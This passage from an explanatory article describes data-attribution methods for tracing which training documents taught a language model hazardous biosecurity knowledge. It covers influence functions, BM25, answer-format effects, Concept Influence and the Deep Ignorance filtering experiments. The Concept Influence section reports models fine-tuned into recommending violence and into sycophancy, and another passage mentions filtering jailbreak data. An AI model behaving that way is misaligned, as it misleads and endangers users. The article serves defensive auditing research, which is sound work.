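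An auditor could still use a proxy model to make a long shortlist and then rescore it with the large model. Based on compute estimates from Khaddaj and colleagues, scoring 80 million sequences with a 125-million-parameter model and rescoring the top 1% with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about one-fortieth of the compute needed to score them all with the larger model. But if the proxy model ranks mainly by words, document C never reaches the shortlist, which is the same risk as with the keyword filter that Grosse and colleagues came to distrust. The auditor could estimate how many documents like C the shortlist misses by rescoring a random sample of the rejected documents with the large model.

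## A test with invented facts and decoy documents

Nobody can say for certain which documents in a web corpus taught a model a fact, so a ranking full of documents that share words with the query may be a mistake, or it may reflect how the model learned. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on documents about made-up functions and rules, so only those documents could have taught it the answers. Their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) measures how many of these documents a method can find.

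Standard influence methods did badly when many documents contained the same fact, and worse when the training data also included decoys that copied the query's phrasing. Keyword search did well throughout.

### Two tasks with known sources

In the first task, each fact is a function that returns the same value for every whole number. For example, f2 always returns v2. Both names are new tokens that the researchers added to the model's vocabulary. Another language model wrote documents of 109 to 170 words about the functions, in the form of tutorials, cheat sheets, test files and four other kinds of text. A sample query is "The output of f2(67) is", and the correct answer is v2. The documents never use the phrase "the output of" or any input from 1 to 100, so the model can't answer by copying a string it has seen.

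The second task teaches rules for sorting objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. A suitcase with a red strap goes to Birch and one without goes to Cedar, regardless of its other three properties. Each document states the rule and lists eight worked cases. A query might describe a valise with a combination of properties that none of the worked cases has. The word "valise" appears in no training document.

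The main experiments use 50 facts. For the functions, Yu and colleagues built separate training sets with 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50 differently worded documents per fact. Models trained on five or more documents per fact answered every function question correctly. Accuracy on the rules, which were harder, rose from 69% with three documents per rule to 96% with 50.

For the functions, the researchers also built versions with one decoy for every true document. A decoy for f2 is a single line such as "The output of g2(31) is v2". It has the query's exact phrasing, the same answer and an input from the same range, but it describes g2 and never mentions f2.

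### Many documents for one fact

Yu and colleagues measured recall, the share of a fact's documents that a method ranks at the top. If ten documents teach a fact and seven of them are among the ten top-ranked documents, recall is 0.7. A random ranking would score about 0.02, or 0.01 with decoys. The columns of this table give the number of documents per function:

| Method | Decoys | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
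|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | No | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK | Yes | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | No | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| EK-FAC | Yes | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| BM25 | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BM25 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The plain dot product of the gradients never scored above 0.12, even without decoys. On the sorting rules, EK-FAC was the best gradient method, averaging 0.19, and BM25 scored 1.00.

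The falls from left to right are not due only to repeating each fact across more documents. Without decoys, every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so a model with one document per fact read each document 200 times, while a model with 50 read each four times. TRAK's collapse is also partly due to compression, since the standard version reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With about 127,000 numbers, its recall at 50 documents per fact was 0.51 instead of 0.07, although decoys still reduced it to nearly zero.

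Repetition causes difficulty in principle because removing one of many documents that state a fact barely matters. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyzes an idealized case in which every such document has a value of exactly zero, so the order at the top of the ranking is arbitrary. Influence scores can also overstate the value of repeated documents. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that two near-duplicates can each look highly influential, although adding both does little more than adding one.

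In CATT, however, the gradients still contained the evidence despite the repetition. A corrected score later found nearly all of the documents for each function, even when there were 50 per function.

### Rare terms and common phrasing

BM25 succeeded because the name "f2" appears in every document about f2 and in no others. In the training set with 50 documents per fact and as many decoys, that is 50 of 5,000 documents. By the formula given earlier, the name's weight is about 4.6, compared with 0.7 for a word found in half the documents. The decoys match the query mainly on words that thousands of documents contain. Yu and colleagues do not explain why BM25 fell to 0.89, but the decoys and queries draw their inputs from the same range, so some decoys may share a rare number such as 67 with the query.

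Lexical overlap can therefore help identify a source when the shared terms are rare, because few documents contain those terms and the ones that do are often about the right subject. Common phrasing is weak evidence of a source, and a method that gives it weight can pick the wrong document.

A hazardous science question about a toxin might name an obscure enzyme and also use a stock phrase such as "which of the following best describes". The model may have learned the answer from a paper that names the enzyme. A quiz on kidney function could contain the same stock phrase but have nothing to do with the toxin.

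A study of unlearning, further training meant to remove knowledge from a model, suggests that technical terms matter a great deal in such texts. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) extracted keywords from a small part of the forget set for WMDP. Unlearning on the keywords alone achieved most of the effect of unlearning on the text they came from. This shows that unlearning on the terms is an effective way to suppress the knowledge, but not that every text containing them taught it to the model.

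A rare term can mislead too. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and on variants of them. Some variants keep an article's subject, name and much of its wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer the test questions. For plainly worded questions, the best of eleven text-search methods put a true source in the top ten 55.7% of the time. A ranking model trained on examples of these misleading variants did so 77.2% of the time. *DataDignity* did not test influence scores, but its variants cover a case that is missing from CATT, where every document that names f2 also states what it returns. Many real scientific papers name an enzyme without answering the question, so BM25's near-perfect recall in CATT probably overstates how well it would do on them.

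Decoys can also make harmful text harder to find. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples in a set of 10,000 harmless conversations and tested whether attribution methods could find them. The methods did substantially worse when the harmless data included safe refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. A biosafety guide that names a pathogen but gives no dangerous instructions might cause similar confusion.

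### How the usual score hides the evidence

A document's influence score combines contributions from all its tokens. Yu and colleagues examined these contributions separately and found that the evidence for a fact is in only a few tokens, such as "v2" in a sentence about f2. Two features of the usual calculation hide this evidence.

One is the standard training loss, cross-entropy, which is −log p for a token to which the model gives probability p. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p described in the opening section. Yu and colleagues replaced it with the negative log-odds:

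−log( p / (1 − p) )

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss, −log p, with respect to p is −1/p, and the derivative of the new loss is −1/(p(1 − p)). The first is the second multiplied by 1 − p, so the two gradients point in the same direction, but the new one does not vanish as the model becomes confident. Suppose that under the new loss "v2" contributes 10 to the score and an irrelevant word contributes 1. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.20, they contribute 0.1 and 0.8 under cross-entropy, so the irrelevant word counts for more.

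The other is averaging over every token in a document. Suppose a true document has 240 tokens, of which ten contribute 5 each and the rest contribute nothing. Its average is 0.21. A 12-token decoy in which one token contributes 6 and the rest nothing has an average of 0.5, so it ranks higher. Yu and colleagues instead averaged only the ten largest contributions in each document, which gives the true document a score of 5 and the decoy 0.6.

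They show the effect of each change on the plain dot product, for one model with decoys and 50 documents per fact:

| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

In the sorting task, one document that stated the right rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 under cross-entropy, and its highest-scoring tokens were mostly item names. With the new loss, the queue names scored highest and the document rose to 12th.

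Much of the drop in recall came from the decoys' short length, about 12 tokens against an average of about 240 to 270 for the true documents. When the researchers summed EK-FAC's token contributions instead of averaging them, and kept cross-entropy, its mean recall with decoys rose from 0.06 to 0.44, compared with 0.59 without decoys. The Anthropic and Cohere studies scored sequences of 512 tokens, so short texts could not have gained this advantage there. The risk is greater in collections that mix long and short texts. Similarly, when Sindlinger and colleagues traced facts learned from Wikipedia, 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb. They attribute this to rescaling every gradient to the same magnitude, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

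TRAK failed because it multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability that the model gives the document's tokens. This weight was about 0.17 to 0.20 for decoys but only 0.007 to 0.009 for the true documents, which the model had nearly memorized. As a result, a decoy ranked first for every query.

Together, the two changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods, but they did not help everywhere. TrackStar reached only 0.13 with decoys. On the sorting rules, EK-FAC improved from 0.19 to 0.55, still far below BM25. The best number of tokens to keep was larger for the rules than for the functions, and an auditor who doesn't know the true sources has no direct way to choose it.

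### Retraining on real facts

CATT is far from ordinary pretraining. Its facts are artificial, each answer is a single token, and the fine-tuning was unusually intense. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, accuracy fell from 49.5% to 31.5% in a model that had learned the functions, and to 19.7% in one that had also trained on decoys. All the models are also the same size, so CATT cannot show whether larger models are less easily misled by phrasing.

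CATT also grades a ranking by whether it finds the documents that state the fact, and doesn't test their effect by retraining the model without them. Models trained without the decoys learned the functions at least as well, so the decoys aren't needed for that. But a decoy ending in "v2" trains the model to produce "v2" after the query's phrasing, so its high score may partly reflect a real effect on the answer's probability.

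To measure such effects, Yu and colleagues used FTRACE-TREX, a set of real facts from *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), with labels for the training sentences that state them. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on about 1.6 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned from those examples. They then used each method to select 11,522 examples to remove, the same number as were labeled as stating any of the 50 facts. They retrained the model several times without each selection and compared its accuracy with that of models retrained on all the data.

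The corrected scores in this table use negative log-odds but keep all tokens. "Similar facts" are other facts with the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces. Falls are in percentage points.

| Removed examples | Fall on the 50 facts | Labeled examples removed | Fall on similar facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, usual score | 8 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, corrected | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, usual score | 30 | 17% | 10.9 |
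| EK-FAC, corrected | 44 | 27% | 15.3 |
| Plain dot product, usual score | 7 | 8% | 3.1 |
| Plain dot product, corrected | 22 | 17% | 8.4 |
| BM25 | 15 | 76% | 2.4 |
| All labeled examples | 9 | 100% | 1.1 |

The new loss therefore helps find examples that matter in retraining, as well as documents that state invented facts. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little further difference here.

Removing every sentence labeled as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Park and colleagues found the same pattern on this benchmark in 2023. Removing the sentences selected with TRAK lowered accuracy by 34%, while removing the labeled sentences lowered it by 12%. They suggest that a model may combine facts, for example that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. It may also learn a pattern, so that a sentence calling a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" helps it call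 a person from Korea "Korean". Errors in the labels may account for some of the gap.

Yu and colleagues likewise found that some of their top-ranked documents teach the form of an answer to a whole class of questions. That would explain why removing the top-ranked documents also hurt the model's knowledge of similar facts, though only about a third as much as its knowledge of the 50 facts. A developer who used the corrected scores to choose which documents to remove would thus remove more of a hazardous ability than one who used keyword search, but would also do more damage to related knowledge.

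Evidence from pretraining also suggests that a model's knowledge of a fact depends only partly on explicit statements of it. Sindlinger and colleagues took facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in their Wikipedia corpus. They removed every sentence they could find that contained both names, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on these facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

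## Answer format as a hidden cause of high scores

The decoys in CATT misled influence methods by copying the query's phrasing. A document can also match a query in answer format alone. In the yeast example, the exam sheet D and the query both require choosing a letter from four options. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* that the similarity of two gradients depends much more on the answer format than on the task. Every WMDP question has four options, so a page of exam questions could rank high because of its answer format and be mistaken for a source of dangerous knowledge.

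### Five benchmarks in seven formats

Format and content usually go together. Tests of knowledge tend to be multiple-choice, so if two of them have similar gradients, either the knowledge or the lettered options could be the reason. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, which gave them 35 datasets. The benchmarks were TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (questions about a supplied passage), GSM8K (grade-school math), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting the output of a program). The formats belong to three classes:

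- **Binary judgment:** the answer is True or False, or Yes or No.
- **Four-option selection:** the options have the labels A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4.
- **Structured generation:** the model writes the answer itself in JSON, a notation for data.

For 64 questions from each dataset, the researchers computed the gradient for the answer tokens alone, given the prompt. They left out the word-embedding table and the unembedding table, which turns the network's final output into a probability for each token. Both tables have separate parameters for each token, so two datasets whose answers are all A, B, C or D would have similar gradients there just because they share those letters. Shared letters can still affect the other layers through the error signals. But datasets with the labels A–D also aligned with datasets with the labels 1–4, so shared letters can't fully explain the alignment.

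Kim and colleagues then compared every question in one dataset with every question in another, which makes 64 × 64 or 4,096 pairs, and averaged the cosine similarity of their gradients. Cosine similarity is the dot product of normalized gradients, as in TrackStar. Because some datasets have noisier gradients than others, they corrected the average using each dataset's coherence, which is the average similarity between its own questions:

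alignment = average similarity / √(coherence of the first × coherence of the second)

For example, if the average similarity is 0.16 and the coherences are 0.50 and 0.32, the alignment is 0.16 / 0.40, or 0.4. These are the results for the three kinds of comparison that matter here:

| What the two datasets share | Pairs of datasets | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Format class, but not the benchmark | 210 | About 0.4 |
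| Benchmark, but not the format class | 70 | About 0.0 |
| Neither | 280 | −0.001 |

A set of four-option math problems therefore resembles a set of four-option science questions more than it resembles the same math problems in true-or-false form.

The pattern was the same in OLMo models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and in Llama and Qwen models. It also held in copies of an OLMo model saved at ten points in pretraining, from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens, and after the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Kim and colleagues did not find that form matters less as models grow. The Anthropic study might lead one to expect that it would, but that study used a model with 52 billion parameters, much larger than any Kim and colleagues tested.

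The near-zero result for the same benchmark in different formats shows that sharing a general task, such as recalling facts or doing arithmetic, does little to make gradients similar when the format changes. It doesn't show that two texts about the same fact would fail to match, because at most 64 of the 4,096 pairs consist of the same question in two formats. If those pairs had a similarity of 0.5 and all the others had none, the average would be only about 0.008 before the correction for noise. Two TriviaQA questions usually concern unrelated facts, so there is little reason for their gradients to agree in any format.

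Apart from its layout, a four-option question requires a model to compare the options and give the label of the best one, which is arguably a skill in itself. Some of the alignment may reflect this skill.

### What LESS selected

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used gradient similarity to choose training data. Their method starts from a few examples of a target task and searches a large pool of fine-tuning data for examples with similar gradients. They reported that training on the selected 5% of the pool often gave better results than training on all of it. They also concluded that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples of the reasoning skills the task requires.

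Kim and colleagues checked the selections that Xia and colleagues released. The pool has 270,679 examples, none from the target benchmarks, and each selection has 13,533. For MMLU, the multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, worked solutions were 2.4 times as common. For TyDiQA, where the answer is a short span of text, short answers were 1.9 times as common.

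Letter answers are 3.7 times as common in the MMLU selection as in the pool, but their share rises only from 0.9% to about 3.3%, or roughly 450 examples. The share of long free-form answers changes more, falling from about 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection. LESS evidently tended to select short answers for a target with one-letter answers, even though few examples in the pool matched that format exactly.

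The check is also observational. Examples with letter answers may differ from the rest of the pool in subject as well as format, and some may teach knowledge that helps with MMLU. The experiment with 35 datasets, which held the questions fixed, is better evidence that format itself matters.

### The risk for WMDP

A search based on WMDP has the problem that Kim and colleagues set out to remove. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, counts 1,273 biology questions in the benchmark, all of which have four answer options. Suppose one is about a toxin, and a page of practice questions for a nursing exam ranks near the top. An auditor may accept the page as a plausible source because it is about biology, but it might rank high only because each of its questions has four options. Document D is easier to reject because its subject is geography.

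The effect is probably smaller in pretraining data than in the fine-tuning examples Kim and colleagues compared, where the gradient comes only from the answer. Every token in a pretraining document contributes to the gradient. An exam sheet of 512 tokens may contain only ten answer letters, so most of its gradient will come from the wording of the questions. Kim and colleagues note that the Anthropic and Cohere studies traced a different kind of text, and they do not dispute the abstract relationships those studies found.

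Kim and colleagues also used plain gradient similarity. A curvature correction might not reduce the effect of answer format much, because lettered options are probably too rare in web text, and documents that mimicked the task's template still scored high after the usual correction in Chang and colleagues' tests. Kim and colleagues did not test EK-FAC or pretraining documents, so their results don't show how large the effect is with either.

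Another objection is that the high score of a text in the right format may be justified. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on such texts often improves benchmark results. In *LLM Distillation for Efficient Few-Shot Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2024), a small model trained on generated questions in the style of ARC Easy, a test of school science, scored 37.9% on MMLU, well above a baseline given only five examples. A model trained on generated MMLU-style questions scored 39.3%. Much of the improvement therefore did not require questions written for MMLU, and practice with the format is one likely reason.

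If so, document D could cause a higher WMDP score without teaching the model any biology. Removing exam sheets could then lower the score while leaving the dangerous knowledge intact.

A retraining test that used only four-option questions would not expose this mistake. The model retrained without the exam sheets would score lower, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the sheets had been a source of hazardous knowledge. The test should therefore also include open-ended questions. If accuracy falls only on the four-option questions, the model has probably become worse at the format.

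### Posing the same question in several formats

An auditor can look for format effects before retraining anything by posing each question in several formats and keeping only the documents that rank high in all of them. The yeast question could have four lettered options, or it could be a statement for the model to judge as true or false. It could also be an open question, with "trehalose" written out as the answer. Invented ranks in a corpus of a million documents show how the check would work:

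| Document | Four options | True or false | Written answer | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (states the answer) | 12 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| B (bread recipe) | 60 | 85 | 70 | 85 |
| C (drying in other organisms) | 90 | 75 | 250 | 250 |
| D (geography exam) | 2 | 4,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |

A cutoff of 100 correctly removes D. B remains because it repeats the query's words in every format, so the check doesn't correct for lexical overlap. The cutoff also removes C because one of its ranks is too low. A strict cutoff will often discard relevant documents like C because influence scores are noisy, so an auditor might prefer to average the ranks.

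The formats need to come from different classes. Changing the labels from A–D to 1–4 would do little, because Kim and colleagues found that datasets with these labels align. Using more formats takes little extra computation if the method computes each document's gradient once and compares it with many queries, as Grosse and colleagues did.

Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) ran the closest existing test in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*. They wrote five versions of the same target questions, with minor changes in wording or layout, and used LESS to select 5% of a fine-tuning pool for each version. They measured the overlap between selections as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. By this measure, two lists of 100 examples that share 65 have an overlap of about 48%.

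| Target | Model | Overlap with LESS | Overlap with Gu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | LLaMA-2-7B | 62% | 76% |
| MMLU | Qwen3-4B | 57% | 68% |
| HellaSwag | LLaMA-2-7B | 23% | 49% |
| HellaSwag | Qwen3-4B | 18% | 37% |
| Average of five benchmarks | LLaMA-2-7B | 48% | 58% |
| Average of five benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | 40% | 49% |

Chance alone would give an overlap of about 3%, so LESS clearly responds to more than the wording. Still, changing only the instructions for HellaSwag changed most of the selected examples. Larger differences in format would probably reduce the overlap further.

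Their own method takes gradients from a single layer, chosen because its gradients are large but change little between versions of a question. It combines the gradient ranking with a ranking by similarity of meaning. The chosen layers were always near the middle of the network, where the Anthropic study also found its more abstract matches. On LLaMA-2-7B, data selected by this method raised the average benchmark score 2.1 percentage points above random data, compared with 0.7 for LESS. On MMLU, LESS did no better than random selection with this model, although format matching should have helped it there.

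The check has practical limits. A question such as "which of these is not a toxin" makes no sense without its options, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a language model to identify which WMDP biology questions can stand alone. A model may also answer a question correctly in one format but not another. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) found consistent differences between evaluation formats, and these differences varied with the task. If the model gets one version wrong, the ranking for that version would trace an answer to which the model assigns a low probability, so a document's absence from the ranking would mean little.

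An auditor could also keep the four-option format and compare subjects. If document D ranks high for the yeast question and for four-option questions on history and law, its format is probably the reason. Chang and colleagues' correction does something similar by shrinking whatever a set of queries has in common. But if all the queries come from WMDP's biology section, they also have biology in common, and the correction could weaken the evidence the auditor wants. Including questions on many other subjects would reduce this risk.

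### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Rewriting the query changes its surface form, but the method still depends on particular words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, replaces the answer with a representation of a concept inside the model.

While a model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction, a list of weights v, for which the weighted sum v · a of the activations a is high when a concept is present and low when it isn't. Concept Influence estimates which training documents would increase that sum:

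score = cᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ d

This is the formula from the opening section with c in place of the query gradient q. Here c is the gradient of v · a with respect to the model's parameters, so it points toward parameters that would make the concept more active, whatever words the model then produces. Kowal and colleagues used EK-FAC for the curvature correction.

Concept Influence was tested on four fine-tuning datasets that make models behave badly. They contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and math solutions with mistakes, and half of each dataset was harmless. Models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on the data, and another language model rated their replies from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user. Removing the top-ranked examples and fine-tuning again reduced the traits. Concept Influence outperformed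 standard influence functions on all four datasets for both traits.

Training on only the most influential examples, those with the highest scores, had the opposite effect. It produced an evil rating roughly ten times as high as training on the full insecure-code dataset, which gave a rating of about 1.

When asked about revenge, a fine-tuned model recommended violence but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by theme and compared which themes each method ranked highest for this query. With standard influence functions, the top themes included legal terms, tax relief and cooking. With Concept Influence, they were conspiracy theories, criminality and the history of slavery, which came mostly from the harmful half of the data.

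The advantage was less clear on OpenAssistant, a real-world collection of conversations. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its score for following instructions from 38 to 67. When the researchers kept only the safest-rated examples, a very small share of the data, Concept Influence did slightly worse than standard influence functions, though within the margin of error. It did better once they kept more than 10%.

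The vector filter, a much simpler method, gave the best result on these conversations. It computes v · a for each training example and needs no gradients. The 5% of the data it selected gave an evil rating of 0.8 and the full instruction-following score of 67. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with about 1,170 for Concept Influence. But the filter sometimes failed completely on the math mistakes, whose connection to evil behavior isn't visible in the text. Such a filter might likewise miss a hazardous contribution from an ordinary methods text, such as the page on dilution.

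### Whether a concept direction would work for science

Kowal and colleagues traced broad traits that appear in many replies. A WMDP question may depend on one fact about one organism, and it is unclear whether a model has a separate direction for that fact. A direction for all of virology would be easier to find, but it would probably give high scores to most virology texts, including those unrelated to the question.

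The direction could also represent the wrong thing. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that a classifier trained to detect a concept can be accurate while relying on features that merely accompany it, and that classifiers deliberately built to use such features were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. If an auditor looks for a "hazardous biology" direction by contrasting WMDP questions with encyclopedia articles, the clearest difference between them may be the lettered options, in which case the direction would reintroduce the format effect. Contrasting WMDP questions with harmless biology questions in the same format would be safer.

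Concept Influence also doesn't entirely remove the query text, because the gradient c still depends on sample replies. Kowal and colleagues took these replies from the fine-tuned model and did not test whether replies in a different format would change the rankings. A better ranking also may not yield a short list of texts to delete, since *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) found that no small subset of training examples was critical to learning a concept.

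### Separating telling words from neutral ones

Another approach is to keep the query text but reduce the influence of its uninformative parts. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* searches for training data with activations or gradients similar to those of unsafe examples. These examples also contain stop words and harmless facts, which can make unrelated documents look similar to them. The paper's method, Denoised Representation Attribution, reduces the effect of these neutral tokens on the comparison. It substantially improved attribution in filtering jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) and detecting gender bias. It also outperformed the best existing methods, which were mostly moderation classifiers.

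Coalson, Bae and colleagues likewise found in *IF-GUIDE* that standard influence functions were ineffective at identifying toxic training records, and they scored individual tokens instead. Both results fit Yu and colleagues' finding that most of the evidence for a fact comes from a few tokens.

For a hazardous science question, the informative tokens would include the names of the organism, the toxin and the mechanism. The option letters and stock phrases such as "which of the following" would be neutral. But the answer to a WMDP query is an option letter, so an auditor would probably have to write the answer out in words before this kind of method could help.

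## Biosecurity texts in the Deep Ignorance models

Two experiments on one family of models used retraining to test whether biosecurity texts matter. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents before pretraining and compared the resulting models with one trained on the full corpus. The comparison showed that a large group of texts mattered, but it didn't use influence scores. Quirke and colleagues later fine-tuned one of the filtered models on biology papers and used influence scores to choose which tokens to remove, but they tested the scores only against a weak control.

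### Filtering before pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens in an annealing phase, a final stage of pretraining with more high-quality and specialist text. All the models had the same architecture, settings and number of training tokens. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, notes in its summary of *Deep Ignorance* that this allows causal claims about the effect of filtering.

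The filter starts with a blocklist of keywords. The researchers took 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set, had a language model extract specialist terms from them, and kept the terms that were much more typical of these papers than of general biology. The final list has 6,178 terms, and the filter flags any document that contains two or more. Many are common laboratory terms, such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells". The blocklist caught 98% of the labeled test documents that contained proxy knowledge, but only 44% of the documents it flagged contained any. The test documents weren't a random sample of the web, so the second figure could be different for the training corpus.

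A classifier can then review the flagged documents. The researchers built it by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on about 198,000 labeled documents to recognize proxy knowledge. They set a very cautious threshold, so the classifier rejects a document if it estimates more than about a 1% chance that any part contains such knowledge.

The strong filter uses only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The weak filter also uses only the blocklist in pretraining but adds the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents. To keep the amount of science roughly constant, the researchers replaced those documents with others that contained blocklist terms but had passed the classifier.

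### Questions that models can answer unseen

WMDP's biology questions are a flawed measure of knowledge, because always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. The researchers set these aside and called the remaining 868 the robust subset.

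The robust subset still contains some questions with shortcuts, because a question stayed in if one of the three models missed it. According to the reported totals, Llama 3.3, the best of the three, chose correctly on about 696 questions without seeing them. Subtracting the 405 removed questions, which all three models got right, leaves 291 correct choices among the remaining 868, or roughly 34%. The other two models reach roughly 29% and 27%. A score in the mid-thirties on the robust subset may therefore reflect little knowledge of the subject.

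Some of the excluded questions probably do test knowledge. On these 405 questions, accuracy fell from 73% for the unfiltered model to 57% with the weak filter and 49% with the strong one. Filtering out texts about biology would hardly lower accuracy this much if the models chose answers only by length or style. For example, if the options of the yeast question were full sentences and only one of them, that trehalose protects drying membranes, was true, a model that had learned this fact could choose it without seeing the question.

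O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models without listing the answer options in the prompt. For 1,076 questions that make sense without the options, they computed the probability of each answer, adjusted for its length, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice.

### What the filters changed

The general average in this table covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and text comprehension:

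| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Robust subset | Written answers | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist (strong filter) | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist (weak filter) | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
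| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

On written answers, every filtered model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. On the robust subset, the weak filter eliminated half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, and the other filters eliminated somewhat less. General performance hardly changed, but only four of MMLU's 57 subjects are close to the filtered topics, so even a serious loss of ordinary biology knowledge would barely lower the MMLU average.

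Lack of practice with the exam format explains little of why the filtered models scored lower, although exam sheet D would suggest it as a cause. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after applying the blocklist to them. Both models gained about 2 percentage points on the robust subset, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

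### A group of texts and its members

The removed documents evidently mattered as a group, but there were roughly 34 million of them (8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents). The benchmark results would look the same if 1% of these supplied all the lost knowledge and the rest were irrelevant.

Many of the removed documents were irrelevant. O'Brien and colleagues printed random examples of annealing documents that the weak filter removed even after the classifier had reviewed them. The examples include an encyclopedia article on a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, a news report on oil prices and a forum discussion about protecting program code from copying. The researchers say their filters probably have high false-positive rates, and *Deep Ignorance* describes both as deliberately erring toward removing too much.

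The table also helps test the effect of shared words. Using the classifier in both phases put documents back into the corpus if they contained at least two blocklist terms but had passed the review. In the annealing data, these made up nearly half of the flagged documents. Accuracy on the robust subset was the same as with the blocklist alone, and accuracy on written answers was 1.3 points higher. With about 1,000 questions, this difference could easily be chance. So the many restored texts that shared specialist vocabulary with the forget set seem to have added little to the ability that WMDP measures.

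This comparison uses only one model per filter, and it doesn't show that every returned text was useless. Some may repeat facts the model learned elsewhere, or may help only in combination with texts the classifier rejected. The comparison also doesn't prove that the classifier identified the real sources. O'Brien and colleagues released another model, raising the classifier's threshold from about 1% to 50%. That filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents. They left this model out of their comparison of filters, so it is unclear whether removing these few documents would have been enough.

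A developer willing to lose 8% of the corpus may not need to know which documents mattered. EleutherAI concludes in its summary of *Deep Ignorance* that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. Attribution is useful when the developer wants to keep as much ordinary biology as possible, or suspects that a filter based on subject and vocabulary has missed a source.

### Scoring tokens by differentiating through training

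Quirke and colleagues used the model with the strong filter to test attribution. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% from WMDP's biology forget set and 15% from the annealing data. This model suited the test because it had previously been trained on few texts like those in the forget set. Most of the proxy knowledge it gained should therefore have come from the fine-tuning data, and the researchers could score every token of that data.

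They used MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which gives every training example a weight, normally 1, and computes how the finished model's output would respond to a small change in that weight. MAGIC does this by working back through the actual training steps, whereas EK-FAC and TrackStar estimate the response from gradients at the end of training.

Suppose a model has a single parameter that starts at 0, and its output for the query equals this parameter. Document P pulls the parameter toward 4, document Q pulls it toward 6, and each training step covers half the remaining distance. P comes first and moves the parameter from 0 to 2. Q then moves it from 2 to 4.

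| Document | Pull on the finished model | MAGIC score | Fall in output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 2 |

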